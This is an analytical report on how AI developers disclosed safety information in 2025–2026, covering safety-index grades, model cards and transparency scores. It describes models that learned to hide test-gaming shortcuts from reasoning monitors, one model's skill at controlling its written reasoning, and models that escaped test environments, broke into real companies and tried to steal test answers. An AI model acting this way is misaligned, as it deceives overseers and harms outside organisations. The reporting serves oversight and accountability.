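### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa also write in the Argon post that, during one training run, Google accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

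Over the course of training, the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the full report's figures. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

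If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects an equal rise in their number, it would have taken 126 by the end. About 89 shortcuts would have appeared in its written reasoning at the start and about 80 at the end, so the number of hidden shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall by about a tenth, even though the total had risen by about a quarter.

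In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests the penalty caused the change. The size of the effect and its relevance to Argon are less certain, because Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model.

Google uses this result to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, so publishing the mistake supports its current policy. Publishing it also did Google little harm, because no customer had used the model and a competitor would learn how to avoid a training error but nothing about how to build a better Gemini. Confirming in September 2026 that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests was probably more damaging.

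Google may also have wanted to reassure researchers who doubt that they can rely on its models' reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, a skill that could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet. A company can therefore report promptly and honestly and still miss something important.

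Few customers will choose Gemini because of an experiment on hidden shortcuts, but the result gives other developers a reason to be careful with the same kind of penalty. The main benefit to Google is probably a better reputation among safety researchers, some of whom it would like to hire.

### Legal exposure or less need for openness

Google usually ranks in the middle on transparency, and a lack of money doesn't explain why. As an established company, it may have more to lose from what it publishes. A damaging admission about Gemini could expose a very rich company to lawsuits or put off customers of its other products. Alternatively, Google may gain less from openness because so many people get Gemini with a product they already use. In the earlier disclosure model, a higher disclosure cost and a smaller reward for safety both raise the threshold for publishing, so we can't tell from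 a middling score alone which explanation is right.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the second explanation somewhat better. A company worried mainly about legal exposure would have had good reason to delay the launch until its safety documents were ready, but Google gave free users the model as fast as it could and published the documents later. Legal caution could still explain why the first model card had so little detail and why Google took months to name any outside testers.

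Public exposure can also increase the pressure on a company that stays silent. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too but had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A less prominent developer with no British office might not have received a letter from 60 parliamentarians.

Google's greater openness about Argon is harder to explain by how it distributes Gemini, because it could still put the model in front of search users who hadn't asked for it. But Google promoted Argon for coding, office work and cyber defence, and business customers for these uses compare suppliers and may ask about safety before they buy. If this is why Google was more open, we would expect it to publish less about models it uses mainly in its consumer products than about equally capable models it sells to businesses.

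## Meta and xAI: two challengers whose safety rankings moved in opposite directions

Meta and xAI both began 2026 well behind the leading developers and were spending heavily to catch up. In the same week of July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI released Grok 4.5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, neither seemed as capable overall as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but both were comparable to models those companies had released earlier in the year. The podcast Last Week in AI (2026) noted that Meta's model came with a lengthy safety report, while Grok 4.5 came with minimal safety documentation. This difference suggests that competitive pressure alone doesn't determine how much a company publishes.

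### How the grades changed

The two companies had already swapped places on the AI Safety Index, whose July edition used evidence from before either release.

| | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Overall score | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
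| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

The ranks make Meta's rise look bigger than it was. In December only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, so almost any improvement would have moved Meta up. It gained 0.22 points but was still far below Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, more than twice Meta's gain.

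Roughly two-thirds of that fall came from governance and information sharing, with xAI dropping a full letter grade in both. The six domains count equally, so each of these drops lowered the overall score by about 0.17 points.

Both domains depend partly on the Future of Life Institute's survey. xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026, the first time it had not done so since the first edition, while Meta did not answer the 2025 survey but answered the next one. About half of the questions are about whistleblowing, and answering the survey also counts towards the information-sharing grade. The swap in rank therefore partly reflects which company answered the survey. Answering is still a kind of disclosure, since Meta's answers gave outsiders details of its whistleblowing policy. But the institute's reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former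 employee from criticising the company.

The institute may also have judged xAI on old evidence. Its grading sheets use the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, although xAI published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting material for the July edition. The newer card probably wouldn't have helped xAI much. Reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, above all the lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The Grok 4.20 card has sections on weapons and hacking and adds one on harmful manipulation, but it still has none on AI research.

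### Meta closes its models and reports more on their risks

For years Meta was the best-known American company to release its most capable models, the Llama series, with open weights. In 2023 it ranked first on the FMTI among the six companies that every edition has scored. Its score fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, when it ranked last of the six.

This drop came before Meta's move to closed models, so that move does not explain it. Wan and colleagues still counted Meta as an open developer in 2025. Meta was also among the companies that submitted their own reports that year, so the drop was not due to a refusal to take part. The index's harder questions explain only part of the drop.

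Open weights are a poor guide to what else a company discloses. Among the open developers in the 2025 index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30.

In 2026 Meta moved to the closed Muse models, which outsiders can use but can't download, and began to report on risks in much more detail. Its safety report for Muse Spark, the first Muse model the institute graded, is at least 70 pages long. By comparison, the evidence on dangerous abilities that the institute took from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) fills about three pages.

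Meta's most important finding was that, without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone acquire or release a harmful agent. Meta judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be "moderate or lower" and released the model. It had also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide what information the model could provide. Meta rated the risk from hacking as moderate. It concluded that Muse Spark's technical skills were too limited for the long, creative work that could make AI development advance faster than Meta could evaluate it.

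Closing the weights probably made the weapons finding easier to publish. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove much of its safety training and run it without the developer's filters, so a company that found a high risk before safeguards would struggle to defend an open release. With a closed model, Meta controls the safeguards and can admit the danger while still selling the product. In terms of the earlier theory, closing the model made disclosing bad news less damaging to Meta. Meta's statements don't show whether this was its reason, and new leadership or approaching legal deadlines could also explain the fuller report.

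Outsiders now have many more of Meta's own test results but can no longer inspect the model's weights to check them. Meta would therefore score worse on transparency in 2026 if the score depended mainly on open weights, but better if it were based on published risk assessments.

Meta's second safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is also detailed in some areas and lacking in others. Reviewers praised its account of how disasters might happen but considered it weak on chemical and biological risks. They also criticized it for not disclosing thresholds and for giving the board no power over releases. In the framework, Meta promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down, but it had not done so when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. Meta also promises to update a model's safety report after a major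 incident. In August 2026, it confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during testing, which gave outsiders an early chance to check whether it would keep that promise.

These documents do not show that Meta's products became safer. Its grade for current harms fell in the same edition. One reviewer cited a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. The institute had added an indicator for such incidents since December, which may explain part of the drop.

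### The dispute over Grok 4

xAI was late with its safety documents even before Grok 4. At the Seoul summit in 2024 it had signed the same commitments as Google, and in February 2025 it published a draft safety framework. It set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts this with Google and OpenAI, which had released some safety information on their most powerful models, though late. xAI did not reply when asked whether a card existed.

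Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Anthropic competes with xAI and had an interest in making it look careless. But his questions were reasonable, and xAI could have answered them by publishing its results.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directed the Center for AI Safety, denied the claim that the company had done no testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no details of the results. In Dye's model of disclosure, a silent company benefits because it might have no results to hide. Hendrycks ruled that out by saying xAI had run tests, so a suspicious buyer who believed him would have thought worse of Grok 4. But xAI may not have finished writing up its results.

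Meanwhile, users were finding problems with Grok themselves. An earlier version had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" that month, and Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and Palestine. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company changed the model's standing instructions and published the new text.

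System prompts are the one area where xAI has been more open than OpenAI, Google or Meta, none of which publishes those of its deployed models. xAI began publishing them after two unauthorised changes to Grok's prompts in early 2025, the second of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. Publishing a prompt takes little effort and may reassure users after a scandal, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. As of the July 2026 index, xAI had not updated the public collection since December.

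The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the model's release. xAI also finished its safety framework that month. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the company almost immediately broke the framework with a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The card and framework still helped xAI place fourth in the Future of Life Institute's December ranking. The institute credited xAI with formalising its framework, including numerical thresholds, and with sharing more about its risk assessments than before. On the FMTI, also in December, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last.

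### Grok 4.5 and a model card written for buyers

xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and now does business as SpaceXAI. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, several safety groups argued in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company, as WIRED reports. The share sale was nevertheless the largest in history until Anthropic's. That isn't good evidence that investors ignored AI safety, because they were buying a rocket and satellite business as well, and some may have paid less than they otherwise would have.

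xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The model card is dated 14 July, six days later, and xAI revised it on 20 July. The delay was much shorter than for Grok 4, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that even this delay may have broken California's disclosure law.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. About 14 pages cover coding, engineering, office work, research and search, mostly with comparisons to competitors, and eight cover hacking, weapons, refusals and honesty. Other developers' cards also advertise a little, but they don't usually describe safety as secondary.

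Some of the safety results are informative. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the known software flaws in a hacking test, close to the 83.8% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. With safeguards on, it complied with 7.8% of the harmful or borderline hacking requests in xAI's own test. Other results are hard to interpret, such as xAI's description of the model's knowledge of dangerous biology as "sub-threshold". xAI doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

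The card also includes data on the model's ability to do AI research, which the institute's reviewers had complained was missing. xAI tested the model on 29 tasks from its own engineers' work, such as debugging the systems that train new models, and compared the results with those of competitors' models. The reviewers wanted such figures as a warning that AI development might escape human control, but xAI reports them under the heading "R&D Enablement", as another of the model's strengths. xAI would still get full credit on a checklist that covered only whether a company had published data on AI research.

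xAI now publishes cards routinely. It released one in August for Grok 4.6, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* links to one for that version. xAI's record has therefore improved in this respect since Grok 4, even though its grade has fallen.

### Regulation, customers and leadership

Meta was behind its competitors in both 2025 and 2026, but its transparency score halved in the first year and its risk reporting improved in the second. This counts against the idea that competitive pressure determines how much a company discloses. xAI's position is also unusual, because SpaceX earns money from two of Grok's competitors by leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

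Differences in regulation explain little of the gap. Meta and xAI are both American companies that sell in California and Europe, so they face largely the same rules. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, while xAI signed its safety chapter, yet xAI's grade is the one that fell. The law does seem to have raised the minimum that xAI publishes. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, which xAI issued for the European market in August 2026, discloses that the model was trained on more than a billion images, some of them from the social network X. xAI had disclosed very little of this kind when the FMTI scored it.

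The customers each company wants might matter more. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers. On that basis, xAI should have become the more open of the two, because it launched Grok 4.5 for programmers and office workers and left its consumer apps for later, while Meta's main business is still social media. xAI also had good reason to look for new customers, since average daily use of the Grok app had fallen by 28% since April, according to figures in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*.

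xAI did write a longer card for these buyers, but it evidently thought they wanted performance and few refusals. It describes its safeguards as "non-intrusive" and promises that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This looks like a dig at Anthropic, whose Fable 5 appears in the card's comparisons "with fallback". Earlier sections assumed that customers put some positive value on safety, even if a small one. A customer whose legitimate work a filter keeps blocking may put a negative value on it, and a company that sells to such customers gains little by advertising how strict its safeguards are.

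Business customers also care about whether their data is safe. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a researcher discovered xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was sending customers' entire code repositories to storage that xAI controlled. These repositories could include passwords and secret keys. xAI said it would delete the data. The 28-page model card, which bears the same date as the article, does not mention the uploads, so a buyer who read all of it would have missed the risk most likely to affect them.

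Leadership is the explanation that fits best, but only if it includes more than the beliefs of the person in charge. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and told jurors in 2026 that it "could kill us all". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been much more sceptical of that threat, as was Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until November 2025. Based on their public statements, one would have expected xAI to publish more about its models' dangers than Meta.

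The people who run the laboratories may matter more. In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its new superintelligence group. Before joining, he had written a paper with Eric Schmidt and Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, warning that superintelligent systems could help people engineer bioweapons. The institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to these risks after the reorganisation, and the fuller framework and safety report followed within months. At xAI the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI's framework gave nobody clear authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Without such people, a company can easily leave a model card until after the launch.

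This explanation rests largely on timing at one company, and Meta also closed its models in the same period. Wang has also argued that "people aren't going to hire us" unless Meta acts responsibly, because a personal AI will know its user so intimately. If he believes that, his caution is partly a response to customers, and the leadership and customer explanations overlap. But if the change depends mainly on a few new managers, Meta's safety reports could shrink when they leave, as quickly as its FMTI score fell in 2025.

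## Developers with little frontier revenue, at both ends of the rankings

Developers with very little of the frontier market vary widely in how much they publish, from nearly everything to hardly anything. Menlo estimates that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take 95% of what American businesses spend on model APIs. The other 5% is split among all other developers, including the three highest scorers on the 2025 FMTI (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) and several of the lowest, such as the French company Mistral. Menlo's figure leaves out sales in China and open models that companies run on their own computers, so it understates how widely businesses use some of these developers' models.

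### What IBM published

IBM sells its Granite models to businesses, mainly through its watsonx platform, and also releases their weights. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. Writer, an American company that sells closed models to businesses, scored 72. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with open models, scored 66.

IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) explains that only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and only IBM let an outside body such as an auditor see the data. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which reproduces the company's answers, the auditor was checking IBM against ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. IBM also named the four organisations from which it licenses data. It reported that building Granite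 3 8B cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and that training used 757 megawatt-hours of electricity.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. IBM wrote that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days and used 832,102 chip-hours. If all 768 chips had run for the full 120 days, they would have used about 2.2 million. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for more than half the time, but IBM doesn't say so. It still got full marks, because the scorers only require a company to publish a clear figure.

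Suppliers to regulated businesses have an unusually good reason to publish this sort of information. A bank that builds a loan-processing tool on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, and its regulator or lawyers may ask where the training data came from. IBM promises watsonx customers uncapped protection against copyright claims over what Granite produces. That promise would be reckless if IBM didn't know what was in the data, so it had to keep careful records anyway, and publishing them takes little extra work.

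IBM uses its openness to sell. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, an IBM researcher describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". The article says IBM chose transparency as much for ethical reasons as for business ones. It gives no sales figures, so it doesn't show that openness won IBM any customers. IBM had also just come first in a ranking, so it had an interest in saying that the ranking matters to buyers.

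### Companies that sell only to businesses

IBM's case fits a broader pattern of business suppliers scoring higher than consumer companies. Wan and colleagues sorted the 13 companies by whether each had a consumer app in Google's app store and an API of its own. Four business suppliers had only an API (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon), two consumer companies had only an app (Meta and the image company Midjourney), and seven had both. The business suppliers averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the companies with both and about 23 for the consumer companies. On the indicators for data, computing power and other inputs, the business suppliers had about five times as many points as the rest.

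Part of this lead comes from who wrote the reports. All four business suppliers wrote their own, and a company that does so can reveal things that no researcher could have found. Only three of the other nine companies wrote their own reports. These were Google, OpenAI and Meta, which averaged 36. Most of the business suppliers' lead remains when the comparison is limited to companies that wrote their own reports, falling from 39 points among all 13 companies to 32.

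Amazon is a bigger problem for the finding. It counts as a business-only supplier under this definition, yet it scored 39 to Google's 41, and the two companies got the same mark on 82 of the 100 indicators. The high average for business suppliers comes entirely from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which also build much less powerful models than the frontier developers. With so few companies, nobody can tell whether these three publish more because of their customers or because they have fewer valuable secrets.

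The sample may also make business suppliers look more transparent than they are. Wan and colleagues contacted ten more companies that did not take part and got no score, including Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company focused on enterprise customers, whereas IBM uses transparency as a selling point. If the business suppliers that refused are as secretive as this suggests, the true average for business suppliers is well below 68.

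Being scored may have made some of these companies more open. AI21 Labs got 25 points in 2023, when the index team gathered the information. In 2024, about half of its points came from facts it disclosed for the first time in its own report, and the same was true of Writer. But AI21 Labs has since stopped publishing some of those facts, including the size of its training data and the computing power and energy it used.

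### How much of the score concerns safety

Wan and colleagues report each company's results by subject as percentages. Converting these back into points makes it possible to separate safety from the rest. The safety column below combines the indicators on risks, on mitigations (the steps a company takes against them) and on monitoring after release, which covers incident reporting and rewards for people who find flaws. The last column covers how companies acquire data, what it contains and how much computing power and energy they use.

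| | Total (of 100) | Risks, mitigations and monitoring (of 17) | Data and computing power (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 16 | 26 |
| Writer | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 6 | 5 |
| Amazon | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 | 0 |

IBM is still well ahead on the safety indicators, but Writer and AI21 Labs lose their advantage. OpenAI, which scored about half as much as either of them overall, comes second on safety, and Anthropic is level with AI21 Labs.

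However, IBM's safety points are easier to earn than they look. IBM lists seven risks it considers: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. It doesn't name cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, which take up most of a frontier developer's system card. The scorers ask for a list of the risks a company considers but let the company choose them, so IBM got the point.

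A company can also get a point by saying that it doesn't do something. IBM got one for saying that it does not measure risk before its safety training, and another for saying that it does not work with any government on testing Granite after release. Wan and colleagues also count IBM among three companies that publish evaluations of how well their mitigations work, although IBM's answer contains no such evaluation. Admissions like these are honest and useful to a buyer, but Anthropic and OpenAI had to run tests and publish the results to get the same point.

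The results IBM does publish are clear. It released the questions it used to test for its seven risks, so anyone can repeat the test. It also requires a model to average at least 0.8 on this test before release. The Future of Life Institute finds that some frontier developers' frameworks lack this kind of numerical threshold. IBM's threshold is simpler to write because it concerns offensive or harmful text, which a company can count, while a frontier developer has to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. IBM's published results, between 0.81 and 0.87, are for Granite 3.0, but the index officially scored Granite 3.3, which came out six months later and can reason before it answers.

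IBM's policy on misuse is weaker, but it also earned a point. If someone uses Granite to cause serious harm, the company aims to respond within 48 hours. However, its executives decide what counts as serious, and the company says only that disclosure "may be made".

This suggests that disclosure harms IBM much less than it harms a frontier developer. A competitor learns little of value from the budget of a $10 million model. Google told the index team that figures for its computing power could help rivals work out its methods, and Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed least about computing power for the models thought to have needed the most. Safety results are also less risky for IBM to publish, since a model of Granite's size is unlikely to produce an alarming result in a test for bioweapons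 knowledge, if IBM runs one.

Having little to protect at the frontier can't fully explain high transparency, because other companies in that position publish very little. Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency. The spread in scores among the smaller developers is the best evidence for this.

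### Low safety grades for four open-weight developers

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not appear on the AI Safety Index, which covers companies nearer the frontier. Four of its nine companies have released open weights and earn little frontier revenue: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI). The Future of Life Institute graded all four in July 2026.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
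|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (of 9) | 5th | 6th | 8th | 9th |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- |

None of the four had published a full safety framework, and all failed on risk assessment. They did less badly on current harms, which the institute judges partly from benchmarks run by outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba did better there than Meta, even though Meta publishes far more about its tests.

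The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had already given Z.ai 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37, both an F. Both rose to a D by December 2025 and then fell again, but their scores are still higher than a year ago, Z.ai's by about a quarter of a point and DeepSeek's by a tenth.

Z.ai was the only one of the four to answer the institute's survey, and the institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Yet it finished just 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't answer. In governance, which most of the survey's questions cover, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba a D-. The institute found that Z.ai had no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers, and a company without them gains little by answering questions about them. Not answering didn't obviously hurt Alibaba's grades. Z.ai doesn't always respond to such requests either, and it never replied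 when the FMTI team contacted it.

### Language and local law

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese companies may publish more than English-speaking researchers can find. They had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searching, but they relied heavily on Google, and the whole team works in the United States. They also used an AI agent to look for information that the human researchers had missed. For Alibaba, it found additional information on 16 indicators, compared with an average of 13 across the six companies it searched. It also missed information that the humans had found on 16 indicators, twice its average, so Alibaba's disclosures were evidently hard to find. The team added everything relevant from both searches to the final report, which reduced the problem, but some disclosures may still be missing.

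The questions may also fit China badly. Wan and colleagues give the example of coordination with government, which may happen through channels that an American researcher would not recognise, but that is only one indicator. Alibaba and DeepSeek each got none of the seven points for monitoring after release, and with all seven they would have reached 33 and 39, still below the average of 41. DeepSeek also took the opportunity it was given to correct its entry.

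The national gap is also small once IBM and Writer are excluded. The two Chinese companies average 29 points, and the nine American companies average 43, or 31 without those two. Mistral, which publishes in English, scored lower than either Chinese company.

Chinese law probably raises Chinese developers' scores on the AI Safety Index. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. Its reviewers criticize all three for leaving the safety of very advanced AI to the government, which they call "complete passivity". The scores might have been higher if the panel had given more credit for obeying strict rules, and would have been even lower if it had counted only voluntary steps.

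### Open weights in place of a safety report

Developers of open models can reasonably answer complaints about missing safety reports by pointing out that anyone can download the model and test it. A system card contains the results a company chose to publish from tests it chose to run. With open weights, researchers can choose their own tests, repeat other people's, and keep using the same version for years. They can also remove the model's refusals to see what it knows, as Meta did with its "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark. Open weights come closer to Grossman's market, where a buyer can check the seller's claims, than anything a closed developer offers.

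NIST, the US standards agency, tested DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The American government is not a neutral judge, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But because the models are public, a researcher who distrusts the agency can run similar tests and compare the results.

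The argument has several weaknesses. Outside tests usually come after release, when nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A closed developer can still change its safeguards or withdraw the model. Someone also has to pay for the tests, and a company as famous as DeepSeek will attract testers more easily than an obscure one. Few outsiders have the specialists and laboratories needed to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

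Weights also can't show what the company found in its own tests or how people have since misused its app. Most of the 17 safety indicators in the table above cover this kind of information, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have a combined two points.

Open weights make safety reports more necessary in one respect, because users can remove the protections. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek described safety tests of its R1 and V3 models in *Nature* in September 2025, and found open models particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. According to the article, no other major AI company had put research on its own models' risks through peer review. DeepSeek therefore deserves more credit than its grades suggest, although the paper came out about eight months after people began using R1 in January.

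### Mistral's fall from 55 to 18

Mistral lost 37 points on the FMTI between 2024 and 2025, more than any other company. Over the same period, the index became harder, Mistral stopped writing its own report, and the scored model changed from Mistral 7B, which has open weights, to Mistral Medium 3, which does not.

The first two changes can't account for most of the fall. Anthropic faced the same harder questions and also stopped writing its own report, but it lost only five points. The switch to a closed model directly lowered Mistral's score by only one point, since open weights are a single indicator, but the company also became more secretive about everything around the model. Its score for data, computing power and other inputs fell from 15 to zero. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

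This is an odd position for Mistral, whose website describes it as a response to Big Tech's closing off, founded to combine innovation with "openness, transparency, cost efficiency, and responsibility". The most likely reason for the change is commercial. A start-up with one small model gains attention by giving it away and has few secrets worth keeping. Once it sells access to a better model, rivals can use what it publishes, so it has more to lose from disclosure. Mistral has not given this explanation, and its policy on datasets also covers its open models.

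European regulation had not made Mistral more open by then. It is the only company on the FMTI headquartered in the European Union, and it scored lowest of the seven that had fully signed the EU's code of practice, although the code was only a few months old. The Future of Life Institute, which first graded Mistral in July 2026, says that the company's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them.

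Mistral still releases other models with open weights, which outsiders can test. Customers of Medium 3 could not examine its weights. Mistral also scored zero on all five risk indicators for that model, so customers could not read which risks it had considered before putting the model on sale.

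## How developers disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026

AI developers seldom have the same bad news to report, so it is hard to compare how openly they report it. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each learned that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. The models should have attacked only fictional targets. Developers often run these tests with some of a model's usual safeguards turned off.

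Most of the incidents happened because Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, had mistakenly left some test environments connected to the internet. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular had also given a fictional target the name of a real internet domain, which the company attributed to human error. The exception was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. OpenAI ran that test itself, and its models got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

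| | When it happened | Who found it | First public account | Did the developer speak first? | What the developer published about causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | No, but it came forward as the source | Preliminary findings, then a long technical report on 26 August |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, by 24 July | 30 July | Yes | A detailed post, then a longer assessment on 9 September |
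| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September | Yes | A short description |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular told Meta in late July | 5 August | No, it confirmed a press report | A brief statement |
| Google | May | Irregular told Google in late July | 18 September | No, it confirmed a press report | A brief statement |

### OpenAI's two accounts

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's security monitoring picked up unusual activity three days later. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day, which was ten days after the hack by Tom's Hardware's count. OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its own models were doing, though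 it disclosed this quickly once it knew.

OpenAI also had little choice but to disclose the break-in. The victim was already looking for the attacker, and OpenAI would have looked far worse if someone else had identified it first.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been trying to cheat on a test by stealing the answers, and promised a technical report. Within three days, it faced growing calls to release more, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points, disclosing in one that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident and a few more during other tests. Hugging Face had by then published a much fuller report, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the two disclosures.

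OpenAI's August account is far more candid than its July one, in which it wrote only that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August technical report runs to more than 30 pages, and METR published its own investigation with Redwood Research, another research organisation, on the same day. In the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how serious this was.

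OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. Either admission would be useful to a lawyer suing OpenAI, so it's hard to see them as public relations.

### Anthropic's search and its correction

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published the report on 30 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

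Anthropic was the only one of the four developers whose first announcement concerned break-ins that nobody had yet reported. It could probably have kept them secret for a while, but it couldn't be very confident of that because Irregular and the victims now knew. It was also preparing to sell shares, and a leak during the sale would have been very awkward.

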